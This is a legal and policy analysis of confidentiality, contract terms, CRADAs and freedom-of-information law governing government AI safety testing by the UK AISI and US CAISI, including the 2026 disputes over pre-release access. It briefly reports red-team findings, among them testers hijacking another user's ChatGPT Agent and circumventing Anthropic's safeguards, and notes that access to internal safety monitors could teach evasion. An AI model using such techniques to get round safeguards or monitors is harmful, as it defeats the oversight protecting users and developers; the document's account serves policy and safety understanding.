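English courts also protect secrets where the parties have no contract. In *Coco v A.N. Clark (Engineers) Ltd* (1969), an inventor had designed a moped and given a manufacturer drawings and other information so that it could make the machine. They never agreed terms. The manufacturer broke off the talks and launched its own moped, using a piston that the inventor had designed. Mr Justice Megarry held that a claim for breach of confidence normally needs three elements:

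1. The information must have "the necessary quality of confidence about it", which public knowledge does not.
2. The owner must have communicated it in circumstances that create an obligation of confidence.
3. The recipient must have used it without authority, to the detriment of the person who communicated it.

For the second element, Megarry asked whether a reasonable person in the recipient's position would have realised the information was confidential. He added that a recipient who denies this bears a heavy burden if the owner shared commercially valuable information in a business-like way for a common purpose. The inventor failed to get an injunction before trial because his evidence was too weak, but the House of Lords and the UK Supreme Court have since endorsed the test, according to Farrer & Co's *Information Matters*.

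A developer that lends AISI an unreleased model without safeguards would easily satisfy the first two elements, since no researcher could reasonably think they were free to share the model. The disclaimers in the published memoranda should not change this, because they deny legal force to the memoranda, and the duty of confidence does not come from them.

Test results are harder to classify, because AISI produces them itself. Megarry discussed a similar problem, in which someone receives a secret design and adds ideas of his own. The law does not let the recipient use the secret as a "spring-board", but Megarry could not see how an honest recipient could separate his own ideas from what he had received. He suggested that in commerce the duty might only be to pay for the use. Payment would do little for a developer that wanted a finding kept confidential.

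A developer could argue that AISI learned of a model's weakness only through confidential access. AISI could reply that the developer gave it access to look for weaknesses, and that it had announced in advance that it would publish some of its results. This is a good argument for publishing general findings, because a developer that knew of the policy could hardly claim to have expected total silence, but it would not justify publishing the design of a safeguard.

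A defendant can also argue that disclosure is in the public interest. In Lion Laboratories v Evans (1985), former employees of a company that made breath-testing machines for the police leaked internal documents that cast doubt on the machines' accuracy. The Court of Appeal allowed a newspaper to publish material from the documents because drivers might otherwise be wrongly convicted. The defence might also cover evidence that a widely used AI model was dangerous, but it would be much weaker for disclosing a working method of misusing the model.

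### The Trade Secrets Act

Section 1905 of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, known as the Trade Secrets Act, makes it a crime for federal officers and employees to disclose certain information they learned through their work, including a company's trade secrets, processes and operations. Disclosures authorised by law are exempt. Offenders face a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and must also lose their jobs. Prosecutors have to prove, among other things, that the defendant was a federal officer or employee and disclosed confidential information, according to the US Department of Justice's archived manual *Protection Of Government Property*.

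The Act applies whether or not the developer signed anything, so it protects a developer that has only a bare memorandum. It also partly makes up for the rule on actual authority, under which an NDA might fail if the official who signed it had no power to bind the government. Even then, a CAISI employee who leaked the model's secrets could go to prison.

The Act punishes individuals but does not make the agency liable for breach of contract. It covers private-company employees assigned to an agency under one particular exchange scheme, but not contractors in general. A developer that expects contractors to help with a test would therefore want them to sign their own NDAs.

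### Secrecy under a CRADA

A CRADA adds separate protections for the partner's information and for the results of the joint work. Section 3710a of Title 15 of the U.S. Code forbids the government to disclose trade secrets and confidential commercial information that it obtains from its partner. This ban has no time limit. If a developer explained to CAISI under a CRADA how its filters worked, CAISI could not publish the explanation while it remained confidential.

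Congress allowed, but did not require, the laboratory to protect results. The director "may" do so for up to five years after the laboratory or its partner develops them, but only if they would have counted as a trade secret or confidential commercial information had they come from the partner. Since 2021, an agency has been able to authorise up to 30 years of protection in total for results that could reasonably need longer to reach the market, such as those on nuclear technology.

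Suppose CAISI finds that a model can plan an attack on a power grid. The developer would prefer customers not to know, and might call the finding confidential commercial information. Even if the developer was right, section 3710a would allow NIST's director to withhold the finding but would not require it. A developer that wanted certainty would have to negotiate a term on test results in the CRADA. Five years of confidentiality would normally be enough, since developers replace their leading models much sooner.

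### Spectrum Sciences v United States

A dispute about bomb-making equipment shows how a federal body can break its promise of secrecy. The US Air Force assembled bombs on a 1970s conveyor that could carry 4,000 pounds. By the late 1990s it increasingly relied on guided bombs that weighed at least 2,800 pounds each, so the conveyor could sometimes handle only one at a time. Spectrum, a Florida manufacturer, began to redesign the conveyor at its own expense in 2000. That October it signed a CRADA with the Air Force to refine and test the improvements together.

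Under the CRADA, the Air Force could pass Spectrum's proprietary information only to employees and contractors who needed it for the project and had agreed in writing to keep it confidential. Each side also had to consult the other before publishing results. Spectrum marked nearly all its drawings as proprietary and stencilled its name on the prototypes in bright orange.

In late 2002 the Air Force decided to hold a competition to build the new conveyor, and put officials from the CRADA project on the purchasing team. One of them asked Spectrum for photographs for a briefing without mentioning the competition. When Spectrum submitted its own proposal, officials circulated it despite an instruction to leave it unopened. The engineer who drafted the specifications had orders not to look at anything Spectrum had produced, but he attended briefings on its work. The Air Force then published a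 draft that disclosed some of Spectrum's improvements and went through it page by page with Spectrum's competitors, one of which won the contract.

In *Spectrum Sciences and Software, Inc. v. The United States* (2008), Judge Francis Allegra of the Court of Federal Claims held that the Air Force had repeatedly breached the CRADA. The government relied on a clause that made Spectrum responsible for its own costs. Allegra accepted that the clause limited what Spectrum could recover for developing the improvements, but held that it did not exclude other damages.

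After a second trial, the judge awarded Spectrum $1,211,754 in *Spectrum Sciences and Software, Incorporated v. The United States* (2011). The government's expert had proposed $477,008, and Spectrum's expert had proposed at least $1,721,373. The award represented the value of the secret information when Spectrum lost it, so the company did not have to prove that it would have won the competition. The award came more than six years after Spectrum sued.

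The ruling is most useful for AI testing in how it treats disclosure inside the government. The Air Force broke the agreement when its officials shared Spectrum's information with colleagues who had no role in the CRADA, before any competitor learned of it. CAISI's evaluators come from several agencies, so a similar clause in a testing agreement would stop them from briefing, for example, colleagues who buy AI systems for their own agency. But the ruling depended on the wording of Spectrum's CRADA. A developer that had agreed to let several agencies use its information could not object when they used it.

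Other companies have proved a breach but recovered nothing. In *Research, Analysis & Development, Inc. v. The United States*, the government published a summary of a company's confidential technology in a trade publication. The Claims Court held that this breached an implied contract of nondisclosure, but found that the company had not proved any loss.

A federal body may breach a CRADA by criticising its partner. A food company complained that the Marine Corps had publicly disparaged it and made its trademarks harder to market, according to Crowell & Moring's *Damages Available For Government Breach of CRADA* (2010). In *D'Andrea Brothers LLC v. USA* (2013), Judge Nancy Firestone held that the government had breached its implied duty of good faith, but awarded no damages because the company would have lost the money anyway. An AI developer could cite the case if CAISI published a harsh assessment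 of its model, but its argument would be weaker than the food company's because a testing agreement is meant to find faults.

### Who decides what to publish

In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government said that the AI Safety Institute (AISI) would "make its work available to the world". Under its narrower policy of February 2024, AISI aimed to publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national security information. The policy does not explain who selects the results, or whether a developer may see or veto a report.

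AISI has changed how it identifies models in its published results. When it published its first results in May 2024, it called the five models red, purple, green, blue and yellow, as Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) reported. In 2026 it published reports that named Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

AISI had tested Astra before OpenAI released it publicly. If the report drew on that early access, either AISI's confidentiality duties did not cover the findings or OpenAI agreed to their publication. Publication alone does not show whether OpenAI had a right to approve the text.

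The companies have also published findings. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic described their work with both institutes, and CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* summarised their disclosures. CAISI had found two new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer. Its researchers combined them with a known technique and could take over another user's agent about half the time. Anthropic said government testers had found a way around its safeguards so serious that it restructured the safeguards instead of patching the flaw. AISI's short post described none of these flaws and referred readers to the companies' accounts.

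This arrangement let the companies describe the test results in their own words, and they had good reason to mention problems they had already dealt with. It is consistent with a contractual right to control publication, but equally with the normal practice in computer security, where researchers tell a company about a flaw and wait for a fix before anyone describes it in public.

The CRADA in the Spectrum case required each side to give the other "ample opportunity" to review a publication and object to it. Neither side had a general veto, but neither could release the other's proprietary information. Under the same terms, a developer could make CAISI remove a filter's design from a report, but not an embarrassing score.

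An institute may also withhold results when no law requires it to. It needs a developer's consent to publish a report that contains the developer's trade secrets. But if a report contains only the institute's own conclusions and no agreement covers them, withholding it is a choice that a minister or a new director could reverse. In 2026, White House officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, which was an order to an agency and did not involve developers' rights. The law forbids officials to release classified results, even if the developer consents.

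### Passing results to other bodies

Both governments have said they share what their institutes learn. AISI's findings feed into its work with "national security partners and international counterparts", according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. In the United States, evaluators from other agencies may take part in CAISI's tests.

Whether a government body may lawfully share a developer's secret with other parts of government depends mainly on what the developer agreed to. In English law, a developer that knew its information would go to the intelligence agencies would find it hard to argue that this use was unauthorised. But a developer that gave AISI access to a model for a study of safeguards might object if another department used the same information to negotiate a lower price. The US Trade Secrets Act has no express exception for disclosure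 to officials in other agencies, but it permits any disclosure that the law authorises, which may cover much official cooperation.

Sharing information abroad needs more care. In April 2024, the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly and to share research insights and access to models, according to the AI Security Institute. Their agreement could not override a promise that either institute had made to a developer, because the developer was not a party to it. This problem hardly arose with OpenAI and Anthropic, because they dealt with both institutes directly.

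Under its memorandum with the Australian institute, AISI could presumably explain a new testing method or share a published result without asking anyone. It might need the developer's consent to describe an unreleased model's weaknesses to the Australian institute, which would have to accept the same duty of secrecy.

### The developers' case and the public's

Developers have serious reasons for wanting secrecy. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven kinds of security risk that come with outside evaluation, including theft of the model, accidental exposure and stolen login details. It found that developers restrict access because of such risks, which leaves evaluators without the information they need. Google supported the study. The study covers private evaluators and not government regulators, but a model held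 in a government laboratory would be just as attractive to thieves.

According to CyberScoop, the material OpenAI gave AISI included unreleased safeguard prototypes, models without guardrails and access to the company's internal safety monitors. Whittaker, in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, adds that AISI could see the monitors' written reasoning. Anyone who obtained this material could learn how to evade the safeguards, and a competitor could copy them.

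The public has a strong interest in the findings. It pays for the tests, and people outside the companies have to decide whether to buy a model, regulate it or prepare for attacks that use it. If developers could veto the publication of bad results, the institutes' reports would contain mostly good ones, and readers would get too favourable a picture of the models.

A report can avoid much of this conflict by separating conclusions from methods. The public can learn how often testers got past a model's safeguards without learning how they did it. A flaw may also need to stay secret only briefly. OpenAI fixed the ChatGPT Agent vulnerabilities within one business day, according to Whittaker, although Anthropic presumably needed longer to restructure its safeguards. Permanent secrecy is therefore easier to justify for a model's design than for a score or a repaired flaw.

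Developers could still object that critical reports damage their business and that they submitted the model voluntarily. This objection gives an institute no legal reason to suppress a result, but there may be a practical one. AISI cannot compel OpenAI to provide its next model, so it has an incentive to avoid upsetting the company, even if no contract gives OpenAI any say over what AISI publishes.

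## How either side can withdraw, refuse or renegotiate

A developer that dislikes how an institute handles its results can end their agreement, or it can stay in the agreement and withhold one model, hand a model over late or with less access than before, or ask for new terms. The institute can likewise close its programme, decline to test a model, rush the testing, or change what it offers. The law treats these acts separately, so a party may be free to do one when another would break a contract.

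### Four acts and three kinds of document

The table shows the developer's position, assuming that any contract includes the previously discussed promise of access to each new frontier model 14 days before release.

| Act | Non-binding document | Contract with a notice clause | Contract with no termination clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending the agreement | Free at any time | Lawful once the notice period has run | Usually lawful after reasonable notice if the contract is open-ended; usually not if it has a fixed term |
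| Declining one model | Free | A breach if access falls due before the notice expires | A breach if access falls due before the contract ends |
| Late or limited access | Free | A breach if it falls short of the promised date or kind of access | The same |
| Changing the terms | Either side can propose changes and the other can ignore them | Both sides must agree, unless a clause lets one side act alone | The same |

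Even if the agreement is not binding, the testers must stop if the developer withdraws its permission, because that permission is part of what makes their attacks on its systems lawful.

A notice clause lets a developer leave the agreement, but only after a delay. Suppose that either side can leave on 90 days' notice, and that the developer must give the institute access to each model 14 days before release. If the developer gives notice on 1 March, the contract ends on 30 May. The developer must still provide a model it releases on 1 April, because access is due on 18 March, and one it releases on 5 June, because access is due on 22 May. It does not have to provide a model it releases in July. The clause therefore lets a developer withhold a nearly finished model only if it is willing to postpone the release.

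If a contract has no end date and no termination clause, English courts usually infer that either party can end it by giving reasonable notice. In Winter Garden Theatre v Millennium Productions (1948), the House of Lords took this approach to a producer's permission to stage plays in a London theatre, which is somewhat like a tester's permission to use a model. In Staffordshire Area Health Authority v South Staffordshire Waterworks (1978), the Court of Appeal let a water company end a 1929 agreement on six months' notice, although it had promised to supply a hospital "at all times hereafter". Six months would cover several releases of frontier models, so a judge might set a shorter period for a testing agreement, perhaps the time the institute needs to finish its current tests.

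American courts generally treat open-ended contracts similarly. The US government also has a special right to end its procurement contracts for its own convenience. In G. L. Christian & Associates v United States (1963), the Court of Claims read that right into an Army housing contract that had omitted it. CAISI probably could not rely on the case to leave a testing agreement that was not a procurement contract, and the CRADA statute has no termination rule.

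Disputes about late or limited access would depend on what the parties had promised and what they had done before. In September 2025 Anthropic said that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations and internal security information (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). If a contract promised "access" and the company offered only an ordinary customer account, the researchers could cite this history to argue that "access" meant more than that. A developer might prefer limited access to an open refusal, since a breach is harder to prove when the testers have received something.

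Changing a contract requires both sides' consent, and English law normally also requires fresh consideration or a deed. The parties can also agree in advance on the form changes must take. In MWB v Rock Advertising (2018), a tenant and its landlord agreed by telephone to spread out the tenant's arrears. The UK Supreme Court held that the change was ineffective because their contract required changes to be in writing and signed. In the United States, the official who agrees to a change must have authority to make it. A party that is free to leave can press for new terms by threatening to give notice.

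### Duties that survive an exit

Ending a contract releases both sides from future duties but doesn't cancel rights either side has already acquired. NDAs usually set how long the parties must keep information secret after they stop working together. Even if an NDA has no such term, the law on breach of confidence protects the developer's information for as long as it remains confidential. The US Trade Secrets Act applies to officials whether or not an agreement is in force.

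The duty to return or delete material depends more on what the parties wrote. In many tests the institute never holds the model and reaches it through accounts that the developer can cancel. When access ends, the institute still has its own material, such as transcripts of the model's answers, scores and descriptions of successful attacks. A developer would want a clause on this material, because a method of defeating one model's safeguards may work on the next. But a promise to delete everything could conflict with public records laws. US agencies may destroy federal records only as the archives rules allow, and British departments have their own duties under the Public Records Act 1958. A careful clause would let the institute keep what the law requires, under the same duty of secrecy.

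The institute needs protection too. If it has shown a developer its private test questions, it will want the developer to keep them out of training data even after the agreement ends.

### Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1

The clearest test of these rules so far involved Anthropic's Mythos model. In April 2026 AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). AISI published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. In June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had received Mythos and a related model, Fable, before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026).

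Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a restricted group of users on 1 September. By 9 September the Financial Times had reported that AISI did not receive the model before release, although comparable American organisations did. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public at about the same time, but had let AISI test it first. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* notes that British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American developers and thought the companies were falling into line with the Trump administration.

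The government avoided criticising Anthropic. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told IT Pro that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", and pointed to the test of GPT-6 Astra. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He added that AISI's "trusted relationships" let it test models that represented jumps in capability across the industry, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

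Anthropic gave no public reason for leaving AISI out. In its launch announcement, it said that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners, including international ones. This doesn't fully explain the exclusion because, as Ticong points out, AISI had been able to test the previous version, Mythos 5, even though Anthropic had also restricted it to selected American organisations after a US government review.

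The non-binding February 2025 memorandum did not require Anthropic to hand over the model. Anthropic could even claim to have kept its promise in the memorandum to "continue" a research collaboration, since it was still reviewing AISI's transcripts of the Mythos 5 tests in September. It had declined to submit one model, and neither side said the relationship was over.

An unpublished access agreement could change this analysis. If Anthropic had promised to give AISI access to every new frontier model before release, launching Mythos 5.1 without a test would have broken that promise unless the company had a legal excuse. No British official is known to have accused it of a breach. This is only weak evidence that no such promise existed, because ministers who wanted access to the next model had good reason to avoid offending the company.

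### The American request and its reversal

When the Financial Times published its story, American pressure was only suspected. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure US systems first because "they're American companies", and that the policy had applied to "every new frontier model".

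There is therefore good evidence that the request was made, but it is less certain that it influenced the Mythos 5.1 decision. Politico wrote only that Anthropic "appears" to have complied, and Anthropic declined to comment. Nobody has published the date of the request, so it may have come after 1 September. AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra does not rule out an earlier request, because US officials could have finished reviewing that model before AISI received it.

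The issue spread beyond one model. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), citing Politico, reported that AISI would not get to test them. Neither company answered Kelly's request for confirmation.

The dispute ended politically when the Trump administration dropped its request after lobbying by Narayan, as the Telegraph reported on 11 October. According to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), the change restored AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Narayan announced the outcome in a speech the next day. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, he credited a recent summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives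 together. Nobody announced a new agreement with the companies, and Narayan based his confidence about future tests on "the conversations we've had".

OpenAI's cooperation has continued since then. On 1 December AISI published tests of GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a simulated company network that had taken five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6.2 Astra breached it in just over five hours, and AISI planned to test other companies' models on it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). OpenAI said AISI had worked with a pre-release version, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Neither Anthropic nor AISI is known to have said whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

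### Earlier disputes over access

Mythos 5.1 was probably not the first major model that a developer kept from AISI before launch, although the Financial Times described it that way. In April 2024, five months after the Bletchley summit, Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only leading developer to have given the institute anything like early access. Meta's Nick Clegg objected to companies having to jump through hoops in every country. The companies had signed no individual agreements at Bletchley, so the government could complain that they had not done what it expected, but not that they had broken a contract.

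In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments it had made in Seoul. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March without publishing full safety information, and told Time magazine that it had given AISI access only after the release. The complaint was political, because the Seoul text did not promise AISI access to any model. The parliamentarians' stronger point was that the signatories had committed to being transparent about how governments and other outsiders were involved in their assessments.

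Google gave AISI early access to its next major model, Gemini 3, according to a January 2026 parliamentary question published on Parallel Parliament. The question asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same for their latest models. Narayan replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on which models AISI tests. Under this policy, a developer can withhold a model, and the public may learn of it only from the developer or a leak.

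### Orders that override an agreement

A government can also cut off access by using compulsory powers unrelated to a testing agreement. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an export-control directive. It ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by "any foreign national", including those in the United States and on its own staff. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, Anthropic suspended access for all its customers because it could not easily separate foreign nationals from the rest. A member of the House of Lords said the company had less than 90 minutes to comply.

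The two sides disagreed about a way around the models' safeguards. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said that Anthropic had prioritized keeping its consumer model on sale over safety. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in three phone calls with officials that the flaw did not let users escape the safeguards altogether. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 in July. IT Pro reported that Anthropic had tightened its safeguards and offered the government expanded early access to end the dispute, so the compulsory controls had helped to produce more voluntary testing.

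Such an order would probably excuse a developer from a contractual promise to give AISI access. English courts generally won't enforce a promise that would be illegal to perform in the place where it has to be performed. In Ralli Brothers v Compañia Naviera Sota y Aznar (1920), for example, the Court of Appeal refused to enforce a promise to pay freight in Spain above a maximum set by Spanish law. A developer that would have to open its American servers to British testers could rely on this rule while a US export ban was in force.

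The White House's September request is a weaker excuse, because a company that declines a request breaks no law. The developer might do better under American law. In Eastern Air Lines v McDonnell Douglas (1976), the appeal court accepted that informal pressure from officials to put military orders first could excuse an aircraft maker's late delivery of airliners. But the officials had statutory authority, and the contracts excused delays caused by government priorities. A developer that wants the same protection should ask for a clause that covers informal government requests as well as orders.

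In June the White House also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). In July CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI would need approval for the lists of partners who receive their cyber models. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that participation was "voluntary", according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

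### Renegotiating the American agreements

The clearest known change of terms came from the government, when CAISI renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships were "ongoing", which suggests that the parties amended or replaced the agreements without pausing their work.

If the 2024 memoranda were contracts, CAISI could not have imposed new terms on its own unless the memoranda allowed it. If they were not binding, CAISI had no legal duty to keep the old terms while it asked for new ones, but in practice it needed the companies' cooperation. The companies could have refused to sign in either case, but RUSI argues that a company newly designated a supply chain risk, as Anthropic was in March, has little leverage to refuse even voluntary access.

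The government can also change who does the testing without amending any agreement. After Executive Order 14409, some officials thought the President had assigned work that CAISI was already doing to a new group, according to Gizmodo's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI the week before. A developer that trusted CAISI's staff might object to working with the NSA instead, but it could insist on CAISI only if its agreement gave it that right.

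### Why developers stay

Developers have kept submitting models even though most could probably stop without breaking a contract. The most practical reason is that the tests are useful. Anthropic changed its safeguards in response to government researchers' findings, and testing before launch gives a developer a chance to fix flaws before customers or criminals find them. A published evaluation can also support a developer's claims about a model. The Star noted that security experts widely cited AISI's report on Mythos. But a developer can get some of these benefits from private evaluators, or from CAISI alone.

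A refusal can damage a developer's reputation if it becomes public. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent", and the story embarrassed Anthropic, which presents itself as unusually careful about safety. The criticism did not visibly change Anthropic's decision, and access returned only after the White House had changed its position. A public complaint in London may harm an American developer less than a dispute with its own government.

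The prospect of government business also gives developers a reason to keep working with CAISI or the NSA, even on terms they find unattractive, but no comparable reason to keep working with AISI. The British memoranda rule out any advantage in procurement, whereas RUSI suggests that giving the US government early access can help a company win contracts and that trusted-partner status may be commercially valuable. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called it "unserious" to base a British AI strategy on AISI for more than another two years.

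Fear of regulation may be a stronger motive in Britain. After the Mythos 5.1 decision, the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex wrote that an institute dependent on volunteers "has no teeth" and called for compulsory testing, and some British politicians have pressed the Prime Minister for stricter rules. Each refusal strengthens their case, which gives developers some reason to cooperate. Compulsion would also have a disadvantage for the testers. The EU's AI Office can demand access to models under the EU AI Act, but RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to be open with it because it is a regulator. AISI has received unreleased safeguards and internal security details that a developer might withhold from an inspector who could fine it. A law that guaranteed AISI access to the model would have to specify that material too.

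## Whether the terms can be read

An agreement's wording determines whether a developer may lawfully refuse the next test or leave the agreement, but outsiders can read that wording in only a few cases. Governments can publish or remove a text at any time, so the last column of the table gives the date of the latest evidence for each entry.

| Document | Full text published | Summary only | Neither | As of |
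|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Yes | | | March 2026 |
| AISI's research memorandum with Google DeepMind | | Yes | | December 2025 |
| AISI's access agreements | | | Yes | October 2026 |
| 2024 US agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | | Yes | | May 2026 |
| 2026 US agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | | Yes | | June 2026 |
| NIST consortium's CRADA template | Yes | | | December 2023 |
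| Framework under Executive Order 14409 | | | Yes | 30 October 2026 |

In 2026, NIST asked the consortium's members to sign an amendment, so the 2023 template may be out of date. It is unclear whether AISI has written access agreements with every developer whose models it tests or only some of them. But NIST has named the companies that signed with CAISI, so anyone who asks for those agreements at least knows that they exist.

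### The unpublished framework

The framework under Executive Order 14409 sets out how developers can offer their models for government review before release. On 3 August 2026, a White House official confirmed that it was final but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported the same day, in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, that the tests and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft.

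The preview gave those companies an advantage. Developers of open-source models were largely left out of it, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Developers who have never seen the terms cannot follow Ropes & Gray's earlier advice to examine them closely before opting in.

The White House argued that parts of the evaluation had to stay secret. A spokesperson added that a document being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it, as quoted in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked for the text in a letter described in Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026). They warned that a lack of accountability "would likely lead to a loss of public trust", according to Semafor's *Anthropic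 skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

The framework was still unpublished on 10 September. CBS News noted that neither the administration nor the companies had to release the results of a review, or even say whether they had taken part. Sam Altman nevertheless told Axios that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and that the process was "productive".

By then the non-profit Protect Democracy had taken the dispute to court. It requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the main American law on access to government records, and on 1 September it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, and the Commerce and Treasury departments. Its case page, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), argues that the executive branch is now choosing which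 companies can release their products. That claim goes further than the order, which does not let officials block a release, but without the framework outsiders cannot check how the reviews work in practice.

Under an agreement with the government in September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories of record: the text of the framework, the terms on which companies join a related clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE, the identities of the "trusted partners" who get early access to models, and the legal authority for both schemes. On 30 October the government refused to release anything. The Information saw the refusal letter and reported it in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

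The fullest public account of the government's reasons is Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an article on a little-known website that summarises the letter and the accompanying index. The government found 30 records, totalling 60 pages:

- a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models";
- a seven-page draft of an executive order dated 24 May, which the government identified as the record on legal authority;
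- 28 emails and letters to AI companies, totalling 46 pages, that identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model.

The correspondence began on 25 June, more than a month before the framework was final, so officials were already clearing partners while still writing the rules. The index lists no agreement between a developer and the government, but this does not show that none exists. According to TechRadar, Protect Democracy originally wanted the contractual arrangements too, but its narrowed request left them out, except for the terms for GOLD EAGLE.

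No court is known to have ruled on the refusal.

### The American exemptions

Under FOIA, an agency must release a record on request unless one of nine exemptions applies. If only part of a record is exempt, the agency must release whatever it can reasonably separate from that part. A requester who is refused can sue. The agency must then justify its refusal to a judge, who decides the question afresh and may read the documents in private.

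Agencies usually defend a refusal to release records with a Vaughn index, named after a 1973 case, which describes each withheld record and the reason for withholding it. Protect Democracy requested one in its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) and asked officials to state what proportion of any mixed document was secret. The government replied that none of the 60 pages contained anything it could separate for release.

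**Exemption 1** covers information that officials have properly classified to protect national defence or foreign policy. The government applied it to the framework, saying that disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". This seems to conflict with the August reports that the framework was unclassified. The reports may have been wrong, or officials may have classified the document later. Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order on classification, allows an agency to classify a record after someone has requested it, but only document by document and under the direction of a senior official. Judges usually defer to officials on whether a disclosure would be dangerous, but they can more easily check whether officials followed the procedure.

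**Exemption 3** covers information that another statute protects. One such statute is section 3710a of Title 15, which contains the secrecy rules for CRADAs. If CAISI's testing agreements are CRADAs, that section protects what a developer reveals during a test. It does not obviously protect the agreement's terms on notice, duration or legal effect, which are neither research results nor secrets that the developer supplied.

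The government relied on a different statute for the framework, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That Act exempts from disclosure technical information about cyber threats and defences that companies share with the government. It might cover a developer's report of a weakness in its model, but it seems ill-suited to a set of rules written by officials.

**Exemption 4** covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from a person or company outside the government. Until 2019, most courts required an agency to show that disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in Food Marketing Institute v Argus Leader Media. Information now counts as confidential at least where its owner keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. The court did not decide whether the assurance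 is always necessary.

A developer that has kept its testing agreement private could probably satisfy this test for the agreement's technical details. The general terms are more doubtful, because the exemption covers only information that came from the developer. If CAISI drafted one set of terms and offered it to all five companies, those terms came from the government. Since 2016, Congress has also required agencies to release exempt information unless they reasonably foresee harm to an interest that the exemption protects, or another law forbids its release. In Seife v Food and Drug Administration (2022), a federal appeal court held that for Exemption 4 this means harm to the company's commercial or financial interests. Disclosing that an agreement is not binding seems unlikely to cause such harm.

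The government has a better case for applying Exemption 4 to the trusted-partner correspondence. It says the names come from confidential customer lists that developers submitted, and companies commonly keep such lists private.

Exemption 5 protects some internal government documents, including legal advice and discussion before a decision. In National Labor Relations Board v Sears, Roebuck (1975), the Supreme Court held that an agency may withhold advice that leads to a decision, but normally not the decision itself. The draft executive order is a typical example of a protected document, but the framework is not, because officials had described it as final.

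The government also invoked the presidential communications privilege, which can cover final documents. But in Center for Effective Government v Department of State (2013), a judge refused to apply it to a final, unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid that had circulated widely among officials. If the White House gave the final framework to companies, its claim under Exemption 5 would be weaker still, because the exemption covers only documents exchanged within or between agencies. The reports show only that three companies saw a draft.

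A developer might delay the publication of a testing agreement even if NIST were willing to release it. An agency normally has to notify a company before releasing commercial information the company submitted, and under Chrysler v Brown (1979) the company can sue to stop a release that would break the Trade Secrets Act.

### The British exemptions

The UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000 gives a similar right to information held by public authorities. A request for one of AISI's agreements would now go to the Cabinet Office, although the technology department may still hold older ones.

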